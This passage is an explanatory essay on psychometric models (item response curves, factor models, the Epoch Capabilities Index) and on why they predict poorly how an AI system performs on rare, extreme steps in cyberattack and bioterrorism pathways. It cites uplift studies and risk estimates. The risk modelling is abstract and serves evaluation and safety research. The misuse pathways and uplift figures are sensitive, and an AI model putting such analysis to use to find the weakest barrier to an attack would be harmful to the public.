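# Rare and specialised tasks as a limit on psychometric models of AI risk

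## How psychometric models predict what an AI system can do

Psychometrics is the statistics of testing. It was developed for school examinations and intelligence tests, where examiners can't observe an ability such as skill at algebra directly and have to infer it from right and wrong answers. AI evaluators have adopted its two main tools. An item response model gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds on a question or task (an "item"), based on the test-taker's ability and a few properties of the item. A factor model explains why scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. Evaluators can use either model to predict results on some items from results on others.

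In a hypothetical case, a company has tested a new AI system on several thousand ordinary items, made up of mathematics problems, programming exercises and degree-level biology questions. Company policy sets a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability above which the system needs stronger safeguards. Whether the system has reached that level depends on whether it can complete one specialised step of laboratory problem-solving, and no system has yet completed that step or anything as hard. Testing it directly would be slow and expensive, so someone suggests using a statistical model to predict the result from the existing answers. The step is a tail task, meaning one harder than nearly all the items used to build the model. It may also be a decisive step, meaning one whose low chance of success largely determines the chance that a whole sequence of steps ends in harm. The company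 needs to know whether the ordinary items can predict success on such a step.

### From a table of answers to a curve

The raw data are a table with one row for each system and one column for each item, holding 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, uses some very large tables. One of them, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, covers 4,416 systems and 21,176 questions. If the rows run from the strongest system to the weakest and the columns from the easiest item to the hardest, a rough diagonal tends to separate the 1s from the 0s, because each system succeeds on items up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it, and that level is higher for stronger systems. This pattern isn't guaranteed, but where it appears, one number per system and one or two per item may reproduce most of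 the table.

The usual way to do that is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a system succeeds on an item, and θ (theta) is the system's ability, meaning whatever helps a system succeed on the items. The other two numbers describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which a system succeeds half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes that point. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses the same equation, with harmful prompts as the items and a safe response as the correct answer.

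Here are three made-up items and two levels of ability.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | −1 | 88% | 95% |
| Middling | 2.0 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 1.5 | 3 | 5% | 18% |

For the hard item at ability 1, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (1 − 3) = −3, and 1 / (1 + exp(3)) is about 0.05.

Calibration estimates these values from real results. Suppose a system solves the easy and medium items and fails the hard one. If its ability were 1, the probability of that pattern would be 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.42. The probability is 0.69 at ability 2 and 0.48 at ability 3, so 2 is the best estimate of the three. A real calibration estimates the abilities of all the systems and the values of all the items together, from the same table of results. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities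 and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

Some fitted discrimination values are unreliable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers split their systems into two halves and fitted the model to each half separately. The top 25 items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful prompts. Adding mild prior assumptions, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical ones, raised those figures to 68% and 76%. An error of that size has little effect on predictions when a system's ability is close to an item's difficulty, but a large effect when the two are far apart. For a system of ability 2 attempting a step of difficulty 6, the model predicts success about once in 400 attempts if the discrimination is 1.5,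 and about once in eight if it is 0.5.

The company in the example is even worse off, because nobody has estimated either number for its step. *Beyond Scores* (2026) gives unseen items neutral default values, 0.5 for difficulty and 1.0 for discrimination on its scale, and relies on a chart of which abilities each item needs for the rest of the prediction. This predicted answers better than the baselines did. But in the trials within a single benchmark (a published set of items with an overall score), the unseen items were a random tenth of the set, so they were presumably about as hard as the others. A neutral default is a fair guess for items like these, but a bad one for a step that matters because no system has managed it.

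### Independence, and what one factor leaves over

Multiplying the three chances together relied on what psychometricians call local independence, the assumption that a system's results on different items are independent given its ability. Across a population of systems, the results are still related. In a pool where half the systems have ability 1 and half have ability 2, a system drawn at random has a 69% chance of solving the middling item. If it is known to have solved the hard item, that estimate rises to 80%, because it is probably one of the stronger systems. If its ability were already known, its success on the hard item would not change the estimate for the middling one.

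Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems systematically violate this assumption. Rewording a question, changing its format or altering the surrounding instructions can raise or lower performance in non-random ways. If one badly chosen prompt format spoils a batch of a thousand items, the thousand failures are closer to one failure than to a thousand independent ones, and the ability estimate will look far more certain than it is. The same problem arises with successes when items share a trick that one system happens to know.

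A factor model has a place to put that trick. In its one-factor form, a system's score on a test is

score = loading × general factor + specific skill + error

The general factor is the ability that all the tests share, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on that factor. The rest of a system's performance is divided into specific skill, which would persist if the system took the test again, and error, which would not. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.8, with scores and the factor both measured in standard deviations from the average. A system two standard deviations above average on the general factor should then score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the test. The factor accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the variation between systems. If repeated runs show that error makes up 10%, specific skill must account for the remaining 26%.

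Truong and Koyejo write the equation with several factors and a single leftover term for each item. One run of a test can support only one such term, because separating specific skill from error takes repeated runs. The separation matters because averaging over more runs shrinks the error but leaves the specific skill unchanged.

The two kinds of model are closely related, because a(θ − b) expands to aθ − ab, which makes the discrimination a the loading on ability. The two-parameter model has no term for specific skill, so it gives two systems with the same θ the same prediction on any given item. Whether this is good enough has to be checked each time. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lists four conditions that an ability estimate does not meet automatically: the number of underlying abilities, local independence, the fit of each item, and stability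 across groups of test-takers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same curve one level up. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, treats a whole benchmark as though it were one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of system m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b and α is the benchmark's slope. They do the work of θ, b and a. Performance is now an expected score, and a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) it goes from 25% to 72%.

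*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, explains that the index uses whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks lack item-by-item results and Epoch wanted breadth. But a system with a one-in-four chance on every item can score 25%, and so can one that always solves the easiest quarter and never solves the rest. The index treats these systems alike, although only the first could solve the hardest item.

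Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, two older systems, so it isn't useful to call a system at 174 "a third better" than one at 130. Since November 2026, Epoch has used a Bayesian calculation that gives each system a range of plausible scores. This lets Epoch state that Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. That probability describes the two systems' relative positions on the scale, but it is easy to misread as the probability that Astra can do a particular task.

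Epoch AI predicts a system's score on a benchmark by putting the system's index value into the formula for that benchmark. In an earlier data set, GPT-5 at medium effort had an index of 150 and scored 87% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. The formula gives the average score for systems at a given index value, but individual systems deviate from it. Claude Opus 4.1 in one configuration and o3-mini at medium effort had almost identical index values (138.59 and 138.58) but scored 40% and 64% on the mock competition.

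Epoch AI's fitting method also matters for tail tasks. The statistical distribution it uses cannot take a score of exactly zero, so the software records a complete failure as 0.1%. A system also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value. These choices are sensible for ranking systems, but they mean that the index gets its information mostly from tests that systems partly pass. Epoch AI acknowledges that scores near 0% or 100% reveal little.

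### Why evaluators want such models anyway

One reason to use psychometric models is that they lower the cost of testing, which matters to a company that has to test every new version of a system. An evaluator who knows the difficulty of every item can skip those a system will almost surely pass or fail and still estimate the system's ability fairly precisely. Jo and Wilson list several projects that use item response models to choose the next question adaptively or to build much smaller benchmarks.

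A single test can also fail to separate systems because it is too easy or too hard for them. Ho and colleagues give the example of o1 and o3, two OpenAI systems of different strength that would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both get zero on FrontierMath. No single test separates both pairs, but a set of overlapping tests can, because enough systems have taken more than one of them to link the tests together. The original fit used 1,324 scores to place 38 benchmarks and 179 systems on one scale. Some third-party notes, headed *Epoch AI*, describe a private version at Anthropic that draws on about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

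A scale that outlasts individual tests also lets researchers forecast by extending the trend in scores. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" systems (those that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for systems without that feature. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it would have somewhat underestimated scores for the following year. A system's score also predicted fairly accurately how long a task it could complete, measured by the time a person needs for it (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect).

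Psychometric models can make useful predictions about benchmark results. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But those benchmarks have plenty of data, which rare and specialised tasks lack.

### Rare, narrow and extreme tasks

People who doubt that a general score can predict a specialised step may mean that the step is rare, narrow or extreme. A rare step resembles few items in the calibration set. A narrow step needs a specific skill that the general factor does not cover. An extreme step is harder than any calibration item. A step can easily have one of these properties without the others. Converting a date from the French Revolutionary calendar is rare in test sets but neither narrow nor hard. Working out where a photograph was taken is narrow, but a benchmark can contain any number of easy examples.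 A proof can be extreme while drawing on the same mathematical reasoning as thousands of easier items.

Predictions about a rare task are imprecise because nobody knows how difficult it is, even if the curve is right and the system's ability is well measured. For a system of ability 2 and an item of discrimination 1.5, a difficulty of 2 means a 50% chance of success and a difficulty of 4 means 5%. If the evaluator cannot tell which is closer, the prediction should be a wide range, which results on more items of the same kind would narrow. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and fall far short of covering economically useful work. This may partly explain a result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six systems on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at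 the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

On a narrow task, the model's predictions are biased, and the bias differs from system to system. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter model assumes a single ranking, in which the system with the higher ability has the higher predicted chance of success on every item. Real systems can rank differently in different fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an earlier fit of the overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. Epoch also publishes versions for mathematics and cybersecurity. Adding ten thousand more ordinary items would measure each system's general ability more precisely but would not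 reduce this bias. For a safety decision, the worrying error is underestimation. Epoch itself mentions that a highly specialised system can get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

An extreme task is harder than every item in the calibration set, so predicting success on it requires extrapolation, even if the set holds hundreds of related items and general ability is the right thing to measure. The prediction depends on the shape of the curve in a region with no successes to check it against, and if that shape is wrong, the predictions will be wrong for every system. Ho and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in 2025. Few systems had done well on their newest benchmarks, so most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers suspected that the fit overestimated those benchmarks' difficulty. If the difficulty of a decisive step were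 overestimated in the same way, the model would underestimate every system's chance of success.

A specialised laboratory step could well have all of these properties, and a single unexpected result will not show which one caused it, though several might. If strong systems all beat the prediction by a similar margin, the estimated difficulty or the curve is probably wrong. If, over repeated runs, some systems consistently beat it and others of equal general ability fall short, the step probably needs a skill that the general factor leaves out.

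## How a few hard steps set the chance that a whole pathway succeeds

Misuse normally causes harm only after several steps succeed in a row, so a prediction about one step matters for what it implies about the whole sequence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws such pathways as flowcharts from the source of danger to the harm, without probabilities. Once each step has a probability, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole pathway succeeds.

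### Multiplying the steps

If an actor has to complete every step, the chance of completing the pathway is

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that an actor who has reached that step will complete it. This can differ from the chance for actors in general, because those who get past the early steps tend to be more able.

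Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps in a pathway and a 2% chance at the fifth. Its chance of completing the pathway is the product of the five, or 1.6%. Their average is 76%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would make the system look close to competent. A system with a 76% chance at every step would have the same average, but it would complete the pathway 26% of the time, 16 times as often.

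Perfecting the four easy steps raises the total only from 1.6% to 2%, while raising the hard step from 2% to 20% brings the total to 16%. The total is the product of the chances for each step, so multiplying one of them by ten multiplies the total by ten, but a step already at 95% can barely rise. Prediction errors carry through proportionally too. If the true chance on one easy step is 90% instead of 95%, the estimate for the pathway is off by about a twentieth. If one step is as uncertain as the rare task described earlier, with a chance anywhere between 5% and 50%, the estimate for the whole pathway is uncertain by the same factor of ten.

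A pathway can have a low overall chance of success even if no single step is decisive. If ten steps each have a 68% chance of success, the whole pathway has about a 2% chance, and no step deserves more attention than the others.

There may also be more than one way to complete a step. If either of two routes will do, with chances p and q, and the actor can try both, the step fails only when both routes fail:

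P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the 2% step has a second route with a 10% chance. The step then succeeds 11.8% of the time and the pathway 9.6% of the time, about six times as often as before. An evaluator who tested only the first route could measure it perfectly and still badly underestimate the pathway's chance of success. These figures assume that the two routes fail independently. If the same missing skill blocks both, the second route adds less, and at worst the step succeeds only as often as its better route, 10% of the time. An actor who can try only one route also has at most a 10% chance of completing the step.

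### Steps that succeed or fail together

If two steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that both succeed is 1%. But the 10% might reflect uncertainty about the system's abilities, with a 10% chance that it can do both steps and a 90% chance that it can do neither. The chance that both succeed is then 10%, which is the maximum because two steps can't both succeed more often than either one does.

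Suppose a system's ability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and every step has difficulty 3 and discrimination 1.5. The item response curve then gives a 5% chance of success on each step at the lower ability and 50% at the higher, for an average of 27%. To estimate the chance of completing the whole pathway, an evaluator can average the two chances for each step and then multiply across steps, or multiply across steps at each ability and then average the two results.

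| Number of steps | Average first, then multiply | Multiply first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 1.6% |

The right-hand column is correct because the system has the same ability at every step. With five steps, the other method's estimate is too low by a factor of ten. When every step gets easier as the same ability rises, averaging first always underestimates the chance of success, which is the dangerous error for a safety decision.

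The product rule also gives the right answer if each factor is conditional on passing the earlier steps. A system that has passed the first step is 91% likely to be the stronger of the two, so its chance of passing the second step is 46% rather than 27%, and 0.274 × 0.461 is again 12.6%. Using 27% for both steps would give too low an answer.

### Trying again

An actor who fails a step may be able to try again. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per try, 50 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. If retries always worked this way, a step with a 2% chance of success would hardly stop a patient actor.

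But the 2% might be the chance that the system can do the step at all. Every try would then have the same result, so the chance of success after 50 tries would still be 2%. In a mixed case, a system might have a 4% chance of succeeding half the time and a 96% chance of never succeeding. Its chance on a single try is 2%, and 50 tries raise that only to about 4%.

In the factor model, retries help with failures that come from error, but they don't supply a missing specific skill. Testing each step once doesn't distinguish the two, since the result is 2% in all these cases. The number of tries behind a published score also matters, because a test that counts any success in three independent tries will give a score of 5.9% for a task that succeeds 2% of the time.

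Retrying also has to be practical. The actor needs to notice the failure and have the time and materials for another attempt. Rerunning a program that crashed takes almost no time or materials. A failed laboratory procedure may set the actor back by weeks, and a failed intrusion may alert the defenders and make every later attempt less likely to succeed.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

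*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project came from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. It aimed to estimate uplift, which is how much more human actors can achieve with help from an AI system.

Each model multiplies four quantities to get an expected yearly loss: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. They multiply the conditional chances of the steps. Where any one of several techniques is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one works. To save work,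 they did not ask for new estimates of factors that already had at least an 85% chance without AI. This loses little, because improving a step that already usually succeeds barely raises the overall chance of success.

The researchers used past incidents, published statistics and expert review to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. To estimate the effect of AI, they linked test scores to attacks using two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench draws on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts were asked roughly how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step if they used an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones.

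No data exist to answer that question directly, so the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence for ten factors at five levels of task difficulty. These specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its figures for implausible values.

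A simulation then combined the estimates, taking all the factors in each run from the same expert. This keeps together the estimates of an expert who is consistently optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and so applies the "multiply first, then average" rule to differences of opinion.

The models account less fully for dependence between steps. The experts conditioned each step on success at the previous one, and Murray and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps. This is true if the expert pictures an attack that has already got that far. If the expert considers only the previous success, the estimate omits some of the evidence about ability. In the five-step example above, that would give 1.2% instead of 1.6%, a much smaller error than ignoring the dependence altogether.

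For the best AI systems of October 2025, the modelled expected loss is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates are higher still for a system that can reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. Expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow these attackers down or mislead them. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall probably comes from the method.

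On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. This gap alone is a good reason to follow Murray and colleagues' advice against using the exact numbers for decisions.

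The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark task got harder, but their estimates of the chance of success at a step were about as spread out for hard tasks as for easy ones. This doesn't show that they found hard steps as predictable as easy ones. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't go above 1, which may hold the spread down. Differences in percentage points can also understate disagreement about a whole pathway, because the probabilities of its steps are multiplied. If two experts put one step at 1% and 10% and agree on the rest, they differ by only nine points on that step but tenfold on the pathway.

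Converting scores to levels of difficulty creates a further problem for decisive steps. One system had solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the researchers' order of difficulty. Their procedure adds up these ranks, which gives 113, and finds how many tasks, starting from the easiest, have ranks that add up to no more than that total. The answer is 14, so the models treat the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and some simplification was unavoidable because they had asked the experts about a single scale of difficulty. But the result no longer shows that the system solved the 41st task, and that evidence matters when judging whether it could complete a decisive step.

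The experts doubted that one benchmark could be used for every step. Many found it hard to use a hacking benchmark to estimate the chance of extracting a payment, which depends partly on negotiation. One argument in their discussion was that earlier AI systems owed most of their ability to general training on text, so a system that was good at programming was usually good at negotiating too. Newer systems get more of their ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), which can make a system very strong in technical subjects but not much better at writing. If so, successes on different steps are less correlated than they used to be, and a calculation that assumes one shared ability may overestimate the chance that the whole pathway succeeds.

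### Whether the hardest step dominates

The example with four easy steps and one hard one assumed that a decisive step exists. The SaferAI models give mixed support for that assumption. For one early step, the experts expected little help from AI that could solve only the easier tasks, a sudden jump in help once AI could solve harder ones, and little change after that. The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks and expected much greater capability once AI got past them. But none of the four main quantities drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios, and the steps that contributed most varied by scenario.

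The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. Preparation, for instance, may almost never fail outright, but it can be done well or badly, and doing it well makes later steps easier. In the five-step example, perfecting the easy steps barely raised the pathway's chance of success because the hard step's chance stayed at 2%. If better work on the early steps raised that 2% to 6%, the whole pathway's chance would triple.

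Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks in which an actor has to pass N independent steps. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, much like the item response curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did occur, a highly powered actor would probably be behind it, but with fewer steps, weaker actors could quickly become the likelier source.

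To see why, consider a made-up example in which 10,000 weak actors pass each step 10% of the time, 10 strong actors pass each step 90% of the time, and each actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Cutting a pathway from five steps to two raises strong actors' chance of completing it by little more than a third, but raises weak actors' chance a thousandfold. An AI system that makes its users nearly certain to succeed at a step has in effect removed that step.

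Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use this result to argue for regulating ESM3, an AI system for designing proteins. They judge that it could make four of the seven steps in such a chain easier and that this effectively shortens the chain, though they describe these judgements as subjective. Counting these steps is not enough to support the argument, because making a step slightly easier doesn't remove it. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. If that step is among the three that ESM3 doesn't make easier, it still limits them.

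Both findings can hold at once, because a step that is easy for an AI system may not be easy for a person. Suppose an unaided person has a 50% chance of success on each of four ordinary steps and a 2% chance on the hard one, for an overall chance of 0.125%. If AI help raises the chance on each ordinary step to 95%, the overall chance rises to 1.6%, a thirteenfold increase with no help on the hard step. Further progress on the ordinary steps could add less than a quarter to that figure, so any large gain after that would have to come from the hard step. An evaluator who looked only at the hard step would have missed the thirteenfold increase.

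For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed specialists about attacks by individuals or very small groups. Many said that no single technical step blocks all attempts today, and that removing one would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. On this view, removing two barriers can multiply the risk, and a test of any one step is an incomplete measure of that risk.

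Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for a wholly new biological agent, one step is tens of thousands, perhaps tens of millions, of times harder than those before it. In his view, that step depends on slow and expensive observation of the real world, so neither better biotechnology nor AI would make it much easier, and only actors with large resources could hope to complete it. Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson. In their model, strong actors are the more likely source of an attack unless the chain of steps is short, so his summary of their view, that weak actors make up most of the danger, is not quite accurate.

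Montague's argument is theoretical and, as he says, made without empirical data, so his ratio is not a measurement. Much of the argument also depends on the agent being new, whereas Righetti considers known agents too. Both could therefore be right about different pathways. A company needs an estimate for each step, specific to the pathway and the people who might attempt it, because a pathway can be hard as a whole without having a decisive step.

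### The AI system and the person using it

Most of the calculations so far are for an AI system that attempts every step itself. In misuse, a person is usually involved too, and may be able to do the step the system can't. The system described earlier, with a 95% chance on each of four steps and 2% on the fifth, completes the pathway alone 1.6% of the time. A skilled technician with a 10% chance on each of the first four steps and 50% on the fifth would succeed alone about once in 20,000 attempts. If each does the steps they are better at, they succeed 41% of the time. Even a perfectly accurate test of the system on the fifth step would give 2%, which badly understates the pair's 50% chance on that step.

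A person can also hire help or buy a step ready-made. Murray and colleagues note that some criminals carry out only part of an attack and sell the result to others. For those buyers, a step that would have decided whether they succeeded now depends on money and contacts. Some barriers are not technical. In the ransomware study, the experts suggested that the hardest part of joining an established criminal group was getting accepted by it, which no benchmark score can predict.

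People can also do worse with an AI system than the system does alone, because they may leave out something important, misunderstand a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI help, novices with only the internet, and AI systems working alone, on biology tasks that need no laboratory. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Novices with AI often came close to the accuracy of the systems working alone or exceeded it, so a system's own score did not set a lower or upper limit on what a person could score with it.

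In psychometric terms, a person using the system is a different test-taker from the system alone and would need a separate row in the calibration table. The benefit of working together depends on which steps are hard for the person and which are hard for the system, so their combined ability isn't simply the sum of their separate abilities or the larger of the two. The benefit also varies between users, so adding the same amount to every system's score wouldn't correct the prediction.

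Righetti's risk model accounts for these differences by estimating success separately for three groups. In a scenario where AI can coach people through laboratory work and planning, he estimates that the share able to complete the laboratory part rises from 20% to 40% among biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, from 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. The same AI system doubles the share for the specialists and raises it at least tenfold for the other two groups, which are also far larger.

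He then multiplies these shares by the size of each group, the chance of escaping detection, the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attack sets off an epidemic. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These are judgements about a hypothetical system, and the width of the ranges matters as much as the central figures to anyone basing a common threshold on estimates multiplied in this way.

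Specialists disagree about which users gain most from AI. In the SaferAI workshop, some expected it to help the weaker members of a moderately skilled group of attackers, which would raise the group's average. Others thought it would change little, because anyone established in the group must already have the relevant skills. A benchmark can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't include any attackers.

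A controlled trial can directly measure how well people perform with AI systems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 trial, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI systems. Participants worked alone for up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model one laboratory workflow. Those with AI access could switch between systems from three companies or use several at once, so no single system's ability score describes the combination of person and systems being tested.

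## What can be learned when a test has few very hard items

To calculate a pathway's chance of success, an evaluator needs an estimate for every step, but ordinary tests give the least reliable estimates for the hardest steps. A result is informative only if it could easily have gone the other way, so an evaluator learns little about a strong system from items it is sure to pass or items far beyond its ability.

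### How precisely a test measures ability

Psychometricians put a number on this, the item information. Under the two-parameter model, the information that an item gives about a system of ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's chance of success. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 when that chance is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The formula compares signal with noise. The chance of success rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), while a single right or wrong answer varies by luck with a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives a²P(1 − P).

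If results are independent given ability, the information from separate items adds up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an ability estimate, is one over the square root of the total, as *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) sets out:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + …)

The table applies this to a test made up of identical items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

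| Ability of the system | Chance of success on each item | Information per item | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Doubling the length of the test still leaves a standard error of 0.53 at ability 4. Reducing it to 0.20 would take about 1,400 of these items or 100 items of difficulty 4, because at that ability one hard item provides as much information as 14 ordinary ones.

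Uncertainty about a system's ability makes it harder to predict whether the system will succeed at a decisive step. Suppose the step has difficulty 6 and discrimination 1.5, and the evaluator knows both values exactly. A system with an estimated ability of 4 then has an estimated 5% chance of success. If the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20, the 95% range for that chance is 3% to 8%. If the standard error is 0.75, the range is 0.5% to 31%.

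Single answers also carry too much weight near the top of the scale. On the 100-item test, the best estimate of ability is 3.9 for a system with 98 right answers, 4.6 for one with 99, and infinite for one with a perfect score. Going from 50 right answers to 51 raises the estimate by only 0.04. One wrong entry in the answer key would therefore hardly affect the estimate for an average system, but it could drastically change the estimate for the strongest one.

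More discriminating items don't make up for a lack of very hard ones, because they separate systems very well close to their own difficulty but hardly at all further away. Raising the discrimination from 1 to 2 reduces the standard error at ability 0 from 0.20 to 0.10, but increases it at ability 4 from 0.75 to 2.7.

Extra items add even less information if their results are not independent. *Enough is enough*, an informal project posted on the forum LessWrong, examined this dependence in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. When a system does better than the model predicts on one problem, it tends to do slightly better than predicted on others too. If the average correlation between these deviations is ρ, then n equally informative problems provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. The estimate of ρ from the whole data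 set was only 0.0008, but even a correlation that small limits the benchmark to the information in about 1,260 independent problems, however many it contains. If the same limit applied to the items in the table, no number of them would bring the standard error at ability 4 down to 0.20. The limit is a rough figure, since other estimates from the same data put it as low as about 520 problems.

Real benchmarks similarly lose precision at the top of the ability range. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used answers from 12 systems to calculate the information in 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The data and basic model came from *Lost in Benchmarks?*, a study of why benchmarks separate the best systems so poorly. At the strongest system's ability level, 88% of the items gave almost no information, compared with 44% in the middle of the range.

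That calculation treated every estimated difficulty as exact. After allowing for errors in the difficulties, Mandujano Reyes found that only 6.5% of items gave almost no information about the strongest system, since an item of uncertain difficulty might turn out to be close to that system's ability. So the 88% is probably too high. But the cut-off for "almost no information" was 0.0001, which is 1/2,500 of the most information an item of discrimination 1 can give, so an item can exceed it without being useful. The same analysis could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of systems.

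Even a very hard test can measure the strongest systems imprecisely. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 29 systems the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions that the systems of the time could not reliably answer. Average accuracy in the analysis was 17%, but the test was most precise at moderate abilities, and its precision dropped sharply above an ability of 0, where the strongest systems were. The researchers had removed 85 of the 513 questions before fitting the model because every system got them wrong, which may partly explain the drop.

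### Items that no system has solved

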